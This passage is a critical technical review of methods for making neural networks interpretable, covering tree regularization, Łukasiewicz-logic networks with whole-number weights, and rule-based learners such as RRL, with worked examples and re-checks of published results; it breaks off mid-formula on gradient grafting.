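The extraction methods described so far have to take the network as it is, even if no small tree can match it. But training can usually produce many networks with different weights and about the same accuracy, and some are much easier to imitate than others. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) proposed tree regularization, which steers training towards the networks that are easier to imitate. Unlike TREPAN, the method fits trees throughout training, and it penalises the network when the trees are large.

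### The penalty

Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty $\Omega$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$\min_W \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(y_n, \hat{y}(x_n, W)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(W), \qquad \Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{path}(T_W, x_n)$$

Here $W$ stands for all the network's weights, and $T_W$ is a decision tree fitted to the yes-or-no answers that the network gives with those weights. The path length of an input is the number of tests it goes through before reaching an answer. If half the inputs need one test, a quarter need two and the rest need four, the average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.

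Wu and colleagues chose this measure because someone working out a prediction by hand follows only one path, however many branches the rest of the tree has. They later tried penalising the total number of nodes instead, but the results were worse. Strengthening that penalty tended to change the result straight from a large, accurate tree to a small, useless one.

Suppose networks A and B both have a total loss of 300, but the tree for A has an average path length of 2 and the tree for B has one of 9. With λ = 10, the objective is 320 for A and 390 for B, so A is better. If B's loss were only 250, its objective would be 340, and A would still be better. With B's loss at 250 and λ = 5, A would score 310 and B 295, so B would be better. The objectives are equal at λ = 50/7, or about 7.1. λ is therefore the amount of extra loss that offsets a reduction of one test per input, on average.

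### A second network that predicts the penalty

Gradient descent relies on the slope at the current weights, but the slope of the path length is usually zero, like that of a step function. A tiny change in a weight usually changes none of the network's yes-or-no answers, so the tree stays the same.

Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the average path length from the first network's weights. This stand-in is an ordinary smooth function, so backpropagation can compute its slope with respect to each of those weights. The procedure runs as follows:

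1. Train the main network and save its weights at each step.
2. For each saved set of weights, run the network on the training inputs, fit a tree to its answers and record the average path length.
3. Add more examples by doing the same with random weights and with the weights of networks trained without the penalty.
4. Train the stand-in to predict the recorded path lengths, by minimising the squared error.
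5. Continue training the main network on its loss plus λ times the stand-in's prediction.
6. Retrain the stand-in at regular intervals, using only recent weights, because old ones say little about the current network.

Suppose, for example, that training has reached network B, and the stand-in predicts that raising a certain weight by 0.1 would shorten the average path by 0.3. With λ = 10, the penalty would fall by 3. If the same change raises the loss by 1, the objective falls by 2, so gradient descent will raise the weight.

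The stand-in has a single hidden layer of 25 units and one input for every weight of the main network. The largest network in Wu and colleagues' sepsis experiments has 41,400 weights, so its stand-in would need over a million weights, although they expected the stand-in to be much smaller than the main network. They typically trained the stand-in on 100 recorded examples plus the added ones, which is very few for a function with so many inputs.

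On speech data, one pass through the training examples took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 with an ordinary L2 penalty. Retraining the stand-in only once every 25 passes cut the average to 2,191 seconds per pass. Wu and colleagues also tried methods that need no stand-in, such as estimating the slope from small perturbations. These either ran far too slowly or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point.

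### Results on synthetic data

Wu and colleagues mainly compared their method with two standard penalties on the network's weights. L1 penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero, and L2 penalises their overall size. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

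In the first test, a network had to separate points above a parabola from points below it, with some labels near the curve deliberately wrong. For average path lengths below 5, tree regularization gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2 at any strength. Strong L1 and L2 penalties made the boundary nearly straight, while strong tree regularization made it a staircase of horizontal and vertical segments. A tree can copy this staircase exactly because each of its tests compares one variable with a constant.

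The second test used sequences of 14 binary variables, seven of which were noise. A hidden process moved between five states, and the right answer was 1 when the process was in its first state and the first variable was on. A recurrent network with tree regularization reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks with L1 or L2 regularization needed an average path length of more than 25 to reach the same AUC.

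With λ = 1, the tree fitted to the network had nine tests and an average path length of 2.96. With λ = 1,000, it had only three tests and an average path length of 1.63, and amounted to the rule "variable 0 is on, variable 3 is on and variable 4 is off". Wu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the true rule, but variable 3 is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree misses about half of the cases where the right answer is 1. The tree matches the network's answers on all 5,000 training steps, so the network misses them too. The strong penalty simplified the network by making it ignore earlier steps of the sequence, which could have provided more evidence about the hidden state.

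### Results on patients and speech

The medical data came from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. For sepsis, the network received 35 measurements every hour and predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. The speech task was to pick out consonants such as "b" and "g" in recordings. At equal path lengths, tree regularization had a higher AUC than L1 and L2 on all three datasets. The difference was 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis (path lengths of 2 to 10), 0.05 to 0.1 on speech (20 to 30), and 0.03 to 0.15 on predicting a dangerously low count of immune cells in HIV patients (10 to 15).

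L1 and L2 are weak opponents here because neither aims at small trees. The appendix of *Beyond Sparsity* allows a harder comparison, with smaller networks that had no penalty at all. These are some of the sepsis results, with path lengths added up over the five outcomes:

| Model | AUC, death in hospital | AUC, ventilator | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.698 | 0.824 | 32.5 |
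| Decision tree trained on the data | 0.702 | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| Network, 5 hidden units, no penalty | 0.736 | 0.880 | 45.4 |
| Network, 100 hidden units, no penalty | 0.733 | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Same, λ = 70 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| Same, λ = 2,000 | 0.723 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Same, λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 26.1 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without reducing accuracy. But the network with five hidden units did better than the large network with λ = 2,000 on all five outcomes, and its paths were slightly shorter. With λ = 5,000, the large network did worse than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the measurements, on every outcome. For sepsis, a smaller network would have worked at least as well as the penalty.

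The penalty helped more on the other tasks. For HIV, a network with λ = 300 beat the ordinary decision tree on all four outcomes in the appendix, with shorter paths, and beat the five-unit network on three of them. For speech, a penalised network reached an AUC of 0.90 with an average path length of 28. The smallest unpenalised network reached 0.92 with a path length of 43, and the ordinary tree reached 0.87 with 59. However, few people could follow 28 tests. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit between 10 and 20 tests and acknowledge that the speech trees exceed it.

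A sepsis specialist who reviewed the trees found the one for ventilators sensible, since most of its tests concern breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for some who had it. This led the researchers to suspect that the data lacked an important variable. Revealing possible gaps in the data is a real use for a tree, although this example rests on one doctor's opinion.

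### The tree is still an approximation

The hospital would still be running the network, and the tree describes the network only where the two agree. Wu and colleagues report a fidelity of 81 percent for death in hospital, 88 to 93 percent for the other sepsis outcomes, 84 to 93 percent for HIV and 85 percent for speech. They argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, because the network should be able to outperform the tree in difficult cases. They also suggest running both models and taking extra care when they disagree. This is sensible, but it leaves nearly one in five predictions about death in hospital unexplained, and doctors may well want an explanation most in these cases.

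High fidelity can also mean very little when one answer is much more common than the other. One of the published sepsis trees imitates a network's predictions about the maximum dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. That network gave the same answer for 98.4 percent of the hours in the training data, so a tree with no tests, which always gives that answer, would have had a fidelity of 98.4 percent on them. The reported fidelity for this outcome is 93 percent, which is not directly comparable because it comes from a smaller network and from test data. None of the reported fidelity figures comes with the fidelity of a tree with no tests for comparison.

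The trees that doctors read also seem to be simpler than those used for the accuracy graphs. Wu and colleagues print four of the five sepsis trees for λ = 2,000, and none has a path of more than six tests. For the total path length to reach the 48.2 given in the table, the fifth tree would need an average path length of at least 28. More likely, the path lengths in the graphs come from fully grown trees, while the printed trees stop splitting at groups of about 1,000 hours. Wu and colleagues say they measured path length on fully grown trees in a later experiment with images.

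### One tree for each part of the input space

A single tree for all patients may have to be either large or unfaithful to the network. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions that make sense to an expert, such as patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure. The regions share one network, but each has its own tree and stand-in.

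Adding up the path lengths of all regions works badly, because training can lower the sum by giving everyone in an easy region the same answer while a harder region stays complicated. Wu and colleagues instead penalise the region with the longest average path:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W) = \max_{r} \; \Omega_r(W)$$

This caused two regions to take turns at being the worst, each growing more complex while training simplified the other, and training took about nine times as long. The solution was sparsemax, a function that spreads the penalty over only the few worst regions. It subtracts the same amount from every path length and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2, the amount is 4.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

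A test with five rectangles side by side, some shifted up and some down, shows the difference. The networks had 250 training points, some with wrong labels:

| Penalty | Test accuracy (%) | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5 | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 91.7 | 10.1 |
| Regional, maximum | 92.9 | 8.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 93.1 | 8.2 |

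The regional versions had an advantage because the researchers gave them the boundaries between the rectangles. On four public data sets, however, adding the region number as an extra input did not help the single-tree version. An automatic clustering program produced the regions for those data sets, so they were not the meaningful categories that Wu and colleagues themselves call essential.

The sepsis regions were meaningful, and some of the trees became very short. For patients with severe organ failure, the ventilator tree only tests whether the consciousness score is below about 13. For those with the mildest organ failure, the tree has three tests, all about oxygen. Average fidelity over six data sets was 89 percent, about the same as with a single tree.

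### Unreliable stand-ins and unstable trees

In 2017, Wu and colleagues reported that strong penalties gave stable trees. On the synthetic sequences, seven of ten runs from different starting weights produced the same tree, and the other three produced similar ones. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely. But in 2019, Wu and colleagues reported that even with a single stand-in, its accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the step size, and repeated runs often gave different results, "making tree regularization unreliable".

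Some of the stand-in's error arose because the standard tree-building program uses a random selection of variables at each split, so the same network could get different path lengths on different runs. Fixing the random choices cut the stand-in's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. Pruning branches that didn't affect the answers also helped. Creating extra training examples by mixing recent sets of weights reduced the error from 0.069 to 0.015. The largest single error was still about 0.3, and the stand-in's slope may be wrong even where its prediction is close. Wu and colleagues argue that a bad step does little lasting harm, because the next retraining corrects the stand-in.

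Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, object that training two linked networks takes a long time and careful tuning. Their alternative needs no stand-in because it is a formula in the weights:

$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_l \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1$$

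$W_l$ is the table of weights into layer $l$, with one column per unit, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term pushes most weights to zero. A first-layer unit with only one non-zero weight depends on a single input variable, like a test in a tree. The second term is small when the columns are at right angles, which discourages the units from all picking the same variable. Schaaf and colleagues compared this penalty with L1, orthogonality alone and tree regularization, and reported that it gave smaller trees with higher fidelity. The formula contains no tree, so it can only encourage small trees indirectly, but its gradient is exact.

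*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests fitting trees to a model's outputs with exact solvers, which search for the best tree within a given size instead of choosing one test at a time. This could produce a smaller or more faithful tree for a finished network. Exact solvers would be much harder to use inside tree regularization, because each retraining of the stand-in can require hundreds of new trees.

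## Networks whose weights settle on whole numbers: Łukasiewicz logic

A tree that imitates a network nearly always disagrees with it on some inputs. If every neuron computed a logical operation, a person could copy a formula straight from the weights, and it would always agree with the network. With ordinary true-or-false logic, this requires step activations, which give gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlos Leandro instead uses Łukasiewicz logic, which has graded truth values and operations that match a neuron gradient methods can train. The match is exact only if the weights are whole numbers, and the main difficulty is getting training to produce such weights.

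### Truth values between 0 and 1

The Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz proposed the first version of this logic in 1917, adding a third truth value for what is merely possible, as Harder and Besold recount in *Learning Łukasiewicz Logic* (2018). A version from 1930 allows every number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its versions of "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" are

$$x \otimes y = \max(0,\, x+y-1), \quad x \oplus y = \min(1,\, x+y), \quad \neg x = 1-x, \quad x \Rightarrow y = \min(1,\, 1-x+y)$$

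For values of 0 and 1, these agree with ordinary logic. In between, "and" is strict, because the amounts by which its parts fall short of full truth add up. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.7, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3, so "x and y" has the value 0.5. Ten statements with a value of 0.9 each have a combined shortfall of 1, so their conjunction is completely false. (Other relaxations of logic multiply the values, which would give about 0.35.)

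The neurons in Leandro's networks use an activation that leaves totals between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else:

$$\psi(z) = \min(1, \max(0, z))$$

### Why a neuron can be a connective

A neuron with inputs x and y between 0 and 1, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1 outputs ψ(x + y − 1). The total cannot exceed 1, so the upper clip has no effect and the output is max(0, x + y − 1), which is the definition of "x and y". With a bias of 0, the total is x + y, which cannot be negative, so the lower clip has no effect. The output is then min(1, x + y), which is the definition of "x or y". Any other whole-number bias makes the output constant.

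Negated inputs work the same way. Since ¬x is 1 − x, negating an input changes its weight to −1 and adds 1 to the bias. A neuron with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 is therefore

- a conjunction of all its inputs, with the n inputs negated, if the bias is 1 − p
- a disjunction of the same inputs if the bias is n.

For example, "x and y and not z" needs weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1, while "x or y or not z" needs the same weights and a bias of 1.

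The condition leaves out the bias of 0, which lies between the two. With that bias, the neuron outputs 1 on inputs of 0 and 1 when at least two of "x", "y" and "not z" hold. In general, on such inputs, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and a whole-number bias b computes an M-of-N rule, where M is n − b + 1 and n is the number of negative weights. The rule is a conjunction when M is N and a disjunction when M is 1.

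Leandro calls the neurons in between unrepresentable and replaces them with approximations. The program tries every way of splitting such a neuron into a chain of two-input neurons and keeps the formula closest to the original. One candidate for the neuron above is "x or (y and not z)", which is wrong on one of the eight binary inputs. The program measures closeness by $\lambda = e^{-\text{MAE}}$, where MAE is the average absolute difference between the outputs of the formula and the neuron. This candidate scores 0.88, but a formula that is wrong on every binary input would still score 0.37.

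The approximation is unnecessary, however. In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved that a function from numbers in [0,1] to [0,1] has a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if it is continuous and made of linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. Leuştean and Macovei (2025), in *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, give this theorem as the basis of the link between the logic and neural networks. Every neuron with whole-number weights and bias meets McNaughton's condition, including the supposedly unrepresentable one, which is exactly

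$$\big((y \otimes \neg z) \oplus x\big) \otimes (y \oplus \neg z)$$

This formula uses y and z twice, and a chain that uses each input once can't produce it. If the inputs are 0 or 1, "at least 2 of x, y and not z" would be clearer than either the formula or the approximation.

### Crystallization

Training produces weights such as 0.7 and −0.2, and crystallization is the process of driving them to −1, 0 or 1. Rounding them all at the end can wreck a network. If ten inputs have weights of 0.4 and all are on, they contribute 4 to the total before rounding and nothing afterwards. One could search among whole numbers directly, for instance by simulated annealing, but Leandro keeps the weights continuous for most of training and moves them gradually. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the function that moves it is

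$$\Upsilon_n(w) = \cos^n\!\Big((1-w)\,\frac{\pi}{2}\Big)$$

and negative weights move in the same way towards −1 or 0. With n = 2, repeated use takes a weight of 0.7 to 0.79, 0.90, 0.97 and then almost 1, while 0.3 falls towards 0. Leandro raises n from 2 to 4, 8 and 16 during the last 15 percent of training, on the grounds that a larger n comes closer to ordinary rounding. In fact it comes closer to rounding down. With n = 4, every weight below about 0.78 moves towards 0, and with n = 16, every weight below about 0.95 does. A weight of 0.7 that goes through each of the four stages once ends up at 0.14. The schedule is only safe if the program stays at n = 2 long enough for the large weights to get very close to 1.

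Leandro compares three ways of training the network before and during this process.

### Levenberg–Marquardt with skip connections

The Levenberg–Marquardt method, LM for short, is a faster relative of gradient descent for losses made of squared errors. It changes all the weights at once by

$$\Delta w = -\big(J^{\top}J + \mu I\big)^{-1} J^{\top} e$$

where e lists the errors on the training examples, J is a table of the slope of each error with respect to each weight, and I is the identity matrix. If μ is small, the weights jump to where the squared error would be lowest if the errors changed in straight lines. If μ is large, the method takes a short step of ordinary gradient descent. The program typically divides μ by ten after a step that reduces the error and multiplies it by ten after one that doesn't. The table $J^{\top}J$ has a row and a column for every weight, so the method is impractical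 for large networks.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* (2016), which first appeared in 2009, Leandro had used a variant of LM that replaced I with the diagonal of $J^{\top}J$. The diagonal entries can be close to zero at the start of training, and when they were, weights of about 0.1 changed by about 47. The new version corrects this, but LM itself does not push weights towards whole numbers, so crystallization still succeeds only on some runs.

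The other addition is the skip connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. If h is the input and F(h) is what the layer computes from it, the result is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \psi\big(F(h) + h + b\big)$$

The neuron that does the adding, called a merge neuron, has two inputs with fixed weights of 1. By the argument above, it computes "F(h) and h" if b is −1 and "F(h) or h" if b is 0. By Leandro's theorem, this holds whatever the weights inside F are, so networks of any depth have some neurons certain to be readable.

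The theorem covers less than this suggests. It holds only if F(h) lies between 0 and 1, but Leandro describes F as a linear layer, whose output can fall outside that range. If F(h) is 2, h is 0 and b is −1, the merge neuron outputs 1, although a conjunction with a false statement should be false. Training must also settle on a bias of −1 or 0, since the merge neuron is useless with any other whole number. Most importantly, the learned weights are inside F, and the theorem doesn't make F readable, so knowing that the network computes "F and h" is little help in understanding it.

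### The straight-through estimator

People round a network's weights mainly so that it needs less memory and runs faster, and the straight-through estimator is the most common way to train such networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), where they used it for neurons that output 0 or 1. The idea is much older, and Jeong, Xin and Yin trace it in *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) to the perceptron, an early single-layer network.

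The program keeps two versions of every weight. The shadow weight w is an ordinary real number, and the network computes with a rounded copy T(w). In Leandro's version, T(w) is 1 if w is above 1/3, −1 if w is below −1/3, and 0 otherwise. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the network with the rounded weights and measure the loss.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each rounded weight by backpropagation.
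3. Change each shadow weight by that slope, as though rounding had not taken place, and round again.

Small corrections accumulate in the shadow weight until they are large enough to change the rounded weight. Suppose a neuron's other inputs contribute 0.4 to its total, the input in question is 0.5, and the right output is 0.9. The shadow weight is 0.30, so the rounded weight is 0 and the output is 0.4. The true slope of the loss with respect to the shadow weight is zero, because a tiny change leaves the rounded weight at 0. The slope with respect to the rounded weight is −0.25 if the loss is half the squared error. Using this slope with a step size of 0.1, training raises the shadow weight first to 0.325, which leaves the rounded weight at 0, and then to 0.35, which is above 1/3. The rounded weight becomes 1 and the output becomes 0.9, so the changes stop.

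The method works less well when no allowed weight gives the correct output. If the correct output were 0.6 instead, the ideal weight would be 0.4. When the rounded weight is 0, the output is too low by 0.2, and the shadow weight rises by 0.01 per step. When the rounded weight is 1, the output is too high by 0.3, and the shadow weight falls by 0.015 per step. The shadow weight therefore hovers around 1/3 for as long as training lasts. The rounded weight is 0, the better setting, for about 60 percent of the steps and 1 for the rest, so its final value depends on when training ends.

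The program computes the loss of one function but updates the weights using the slope of another. *Q-MINO* (2026) warns that this mismatch can be especially harmful when weights have very few possible values, and Leandro's weights have only three. According to *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026), the estimated slope is generally neither a gradient of the actual loss nor a subgradient, the usual substitute when a function has corners. The standard proofs that small steps reduce the loss therefore don't apply.

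Jeong and colleagues prove that the method can still find the right weights in a simple case, a two-layer network whose first layer has step activations and weights limited to two values. With n inputs drawn from a normal distribution, a number of examples proportional to n² is enough for the average of the weights over training to converge. Their proof requires a number proportional to n⁴ for the current weights to keep reaching the right answer. If the labels contain random errors, the weights repeatedly reach the best setting and leave it. In their experiments, the method failed on some other distributions until they normalized the data. Leandro's inputs are mostly 0s and 1s, so these guarantees don't apply to them.

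The estimator always ends with whole-number weights, but so does any method that ends by rounding. Leandro is also inconsistent about the final rounding. In the text, the final weights are T(w), with the threshold of 1/3, but the published algorithm rounds shadow weights to the nearest whole number, a threshold of 1/2. If the program follows the algorithm, a shadow weight of 0.4 counts as 1 for most of training and as 0 in the finished network.

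### A penalty on fractional weights

Leandro's remaining method adds two penalties to the mean squared error. One is the L1 penalty, which pushes every weight towards 0. The other is the sum of w²(1 − w²) over all the weights. For weights between −1 and 1, this second penalty is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and highest at about −0.71 and 0.71, and Leandro describes it as having a well at each whole number. The program minimizes only the error for the first 65 percent of training, then phases in the penalties and multiplies their strength by ten near the end.

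The penalty w²(1 − w²) has a local minimum only at 0. Its slope at w = 1 is −2, so the penalty keeps falling as the weight grows past 1, reaching −2.8 at w = 1.5. A weight that passes 1 comes back only because the program finally clips all weights to the range from −1 to 1. Squaring the bracket, to give w²(1 − w²)², would create minima at −1, 0 and 1. As it stands, both penalties push weights below 0.71 towards 0, their only stable target, where a weight has no effect. This may partly explain why the method so often produced a network that gives everyone the same answer.

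### Results on six data sets

Leandro began with error-free truth tables from known formulas. LM recovered $(x_4 \Rightarrow x_6) \otimes (x_6 \Rightarrow x_2)$ exactly in five of ten trials, and $x_1 \otimes (x_3 \Rightarrow x_6)$ in one of ten. On the first formula, all ten networks trained with the penalty returned 0 for every input.

The main test ran each method ten times on each of six public data sets. Three of these are the MONK's problems, artificial puzzles about robots that researchers devised in 1991 to compare learning programs. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The second column shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common answer.

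| Data set | Constant answer | LM with skip connections | Straight-through | Penalty | LM trials that crystallized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 60.0 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 67.1 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2 | 63.2 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 0 of 10 |

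Networks trained with the straight-through estimator or the penalty settled on whole-number weights in every trial. The breast cancer figure for LM comes from networks that still had fractional weights. Skip connections seemed to help LM on heart disease, where its networks settled on whole-number weights in nine trials with skip connections and in none without them.

Leandro focuses on which method is best for each data set and concludes that none is best on all of them. A more revealing comparison is with giving every case the same answer. On mushrooms, heart disease and breast cancer, no method's average is even one point better than that. The penalty gave identical results in all ten trials on five data sets, and Leandro acknowledges that those networks had collapsed to a constant output. On MONK-3, that output was the less common answer.

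These problems are not especially difficult. In *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, with a penalty on large weights, scored 100 percent on MONK-1 and MONK-2 and 97.2 percent on MONK-3. Leandro's earlier paper reported a whole-number network with 100 percent accuracy on all 8,124 cases in the mushroom data. The earlier procedure threw away any network that did badly and started again, so its result is a best case, while the new table averages every trial. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new mushroom results vary so little that no single trial can have exceeded about 79 percent.

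The data may also have changed. Leandro lists 12,374 mushrooms and says that half belong to each class. If so, giving the same answer every time would score 50 percent, not 66. The earlier paper had added invented inedible mushrooms to a reduced version of the data to speed up training. If the 4,250 extra cases are also invented inedible mushrooms, 66.0 percent of the whole set is inedible, which matches the table.

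### Checking the MONK-3 formula

According to Leandro, only one trial in the entire comparison produced a formula that is exact at every neuron. It came from LM on MONK-3, took six steps of training and scored 97.2 percent, against an average of 71.4 percent for the same method:

$$F = \neg(\text{body shape} \oplus \text{jacket colour})$$

The network had a separate yes-or-no input for each shape and colour, and the accuracy is consistent with the two inputs here being "octagonal body" and "blue jacket". If so, the formula selects robots that have neither. The skip connection contributes nothing to the formula, because its own trained weights became the same as those of the layer it was meant to bypass. The merge neuron therefore computes "y and y", where y is "octagonal body or blue jacket", and this equals y when the inputs are 0 or 1.

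Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8 percent of errors to wrong labels, since MONK-3 has deliberate errors in 5 percent of its data. This can't be right, because the test data have no wrong labels. Thrun and colleagues put six wrong labels among the 122 training examples and tested programs on all 432 possible robots, all correctly labeled. The data set's documentation, as copied on Hugging Face, also says the noise was added to the training set.

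The errors come from a missing part of the rule. The published definition of MONK-3 selects a robot if

- its jacket is green and it is holding a sword, or
- its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal.

The formula covers only the second condition, so it is wrong about robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. These robots can have any of three head shapes, may or may not smile, and may or may not wear a tie, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 of them. They make up 2.8 percent of the 432 robots and account for every error.

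The missing condition is hard to learn, because a random training set of 122 robots would contain only three or four of the 12, and six wrong labels. In 1991 a rule-learning program called AQ17-FCLS found the same incomplete rule and also scored 97.2 percent. Another, AQ14-NT, which discards training examples that fit no strong pattern, found both conditions and scored 100 percent. Leandro's formula is still a good result for a network, but it is not the full rule, although the paper claims it is.

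### The heart-disease formula

Leandro's other main example comes from a network trained with the penalty, which kept five of the 22 inputs:

$$\text{disease} = \neg(\neg p \otimes \neg d \otimes \neg v) \otimes \neg(r \otimes \neg v \otimes \neg a)$$

Here p is resting blood pressure, d is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, v is the number of major blood vessels that show up on a type of X-ray, r is the highest heart rate reached, and a is 1 if the patient has no chest pain. All except a are on a scale from 0 to 1. Leandro's table wrongly describes v as the number of vessels that have narrowed by more than half. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, doctors based the diagnosis on narrowing of that degree, so a formula that used it would have the diagnosis in its input.

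Written as arithmetic, the formula is

$$\text{disease} = \max\big(0,\; \min(1,\, p+d+v) + \min(1,\, 1-r+v+a) - 1\big)$$

One of Leandro's patients has p = 0.27, r = 0.79 and zero for everything else. By the ranges in SCI2S's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set*, these values correspond to a blood pressure of about 123 and a top heart rate of about 174. The two parts of the formula are 0.27 and 0.21, which add up to less than 1, so the result is 0 and the patient is classified as healthy. If one of the three vessels had shown up on the X-ray, v would be 0.33, the parts would be 0.60 and 0.54, and the result would be 0.15. With two vessels, the result would be 0.81, above the 0.5 threshold for disease.

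A doctor can also look for odd consequences, which is harder with an ordinary network. If a is 1, the second part is always 1, and the result is p + d + v, capped at 1. A patient with no chest pain and a blood pressure above 147 therefore counts as having heart disease, whatever the other measurements are.

All three neurons in this formula meet the exact condition for a conjunction, so Leandro's count of one exact formula seems too low. The reported accuracy is a bigger problem. Leandro gives 85.0 percent for the formula, but the results table gives the penalty method a mean of 60.0 percent on heart disease, with no variation across the ten trials. If one trial had scored 85 percent and the other nine 60, the mean would have been 62.5 percent. The formula may come from a separate run with other settings, but the paper presents it as one of the trials.

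## Learning rule sets by gradient descent, and what their accuracy comes from

Leandro's training methods rarely produced a network in which every neuron computes a readable operation. Other researchers build the network from "and" and "or" units, so training only selects which inputs each unit uses.

### Layers of ANDs and ORs

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of this kind, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). Its first layer turns numbers into true-or-false conditions, such as "age above 36", by comparing them with randomly chosen bounds. The next layers contain "and" units and "or" units. Each input to a unit has a switch, which is 1 if the unit uses the input and 0 if it doesn't. An "and" unit whose switches are on only for "age above 36" and "married" computes the rule "age above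 36 and married". The last layer gives each rule a weight for each class, adds up the weights of the rules that hold, and picks the class with the highest total.

Stacking the layers gives longer rules. An "or" unit that takes its inputs from "and" units computes rules like "(a and b) or (c and d)", and the opposite order gives "(a or b) and (c or d)". RRL allows both orders because translating a rule from one to the other can make it much longer. A rule that joins ten brackets of the form "(a or b)" with "and" has 20 conditions. Written as an "or" of "and" clauses, the same rule has 1,024 clauses and 10,240 conditions.

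Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that is only ever 0 or 1. RRL therefore stores a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1 for each switch and uses soft versions of the two operations, where $h_j$ is the value of input $j$:

$$\text{and}(h,w) = \prod_j \big(1 - w_j(1-h_j)\big), \qquad \text{or}(h,w) = 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - w_j h_j\big)$$

If $w_j$ is 0, the factor for input $j$ is 1, so the input has no effect. If all weights and inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas give exactly the logical "and" and "or" of the inputs with weight 1.

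### Long products starve the gradient

An "and" unit multiplies its factors, so the slope of its output with respect to one factor is the product of all the others. If a unit has 21 factors and 20 of them are 0.5, the slope with respect to the remaining one is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, and gradient descent barely changes that factor's weight. Units in these networks can have hundreds of inputs.

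Wang and colleagues pass the product $v$ through the function $1/(1-\ln v)$, which is also 1 when $v$ is 1 and approaches 0 as $v$ does, but much more slowly. If all 21 factors are 0.5, the slope rises from about 0.000001 to 0.008. Without this change, training failed on a data set whose 561 inputs are smartphone measurements of people's movements. It still worked on a data set with 4,714 inputs about Facebook pages. Fewer than 30 of those inputs are on in any case, so most factors in the first "or" units are exactly 1.

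### Gradient grafting

The finished RRL rounds every weight above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. As in Leandro's networks, rounding can completely change what a unit does. Suppose an "and" unit has 20 inputs, all false, each with a weight of 0.4. Its soft output is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004. Rounding sets all 20 weights to 0, which leaves the unit with no conditions, and an "and" with no conditions outputs 1.

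The straight-through estimator avoids this problem, but it needs a useful slope at the rounded weights, and there usually isn't one. For an "or" unit in the original formula, the slope with respect to a switch is zero unless the switch's input is on and every other connected input is off.

Wang and colleagues' solution, gradient grafting, runs the rounded network and its soft twin side by side. If $\bar Y$ is the output of the rounded network, $\hat Y$ that of the soft one, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the step size, each step is

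$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \; \frac{\partial L(\bar Y)}{\partial \bar Y} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat Y}{\partial \theta}$$

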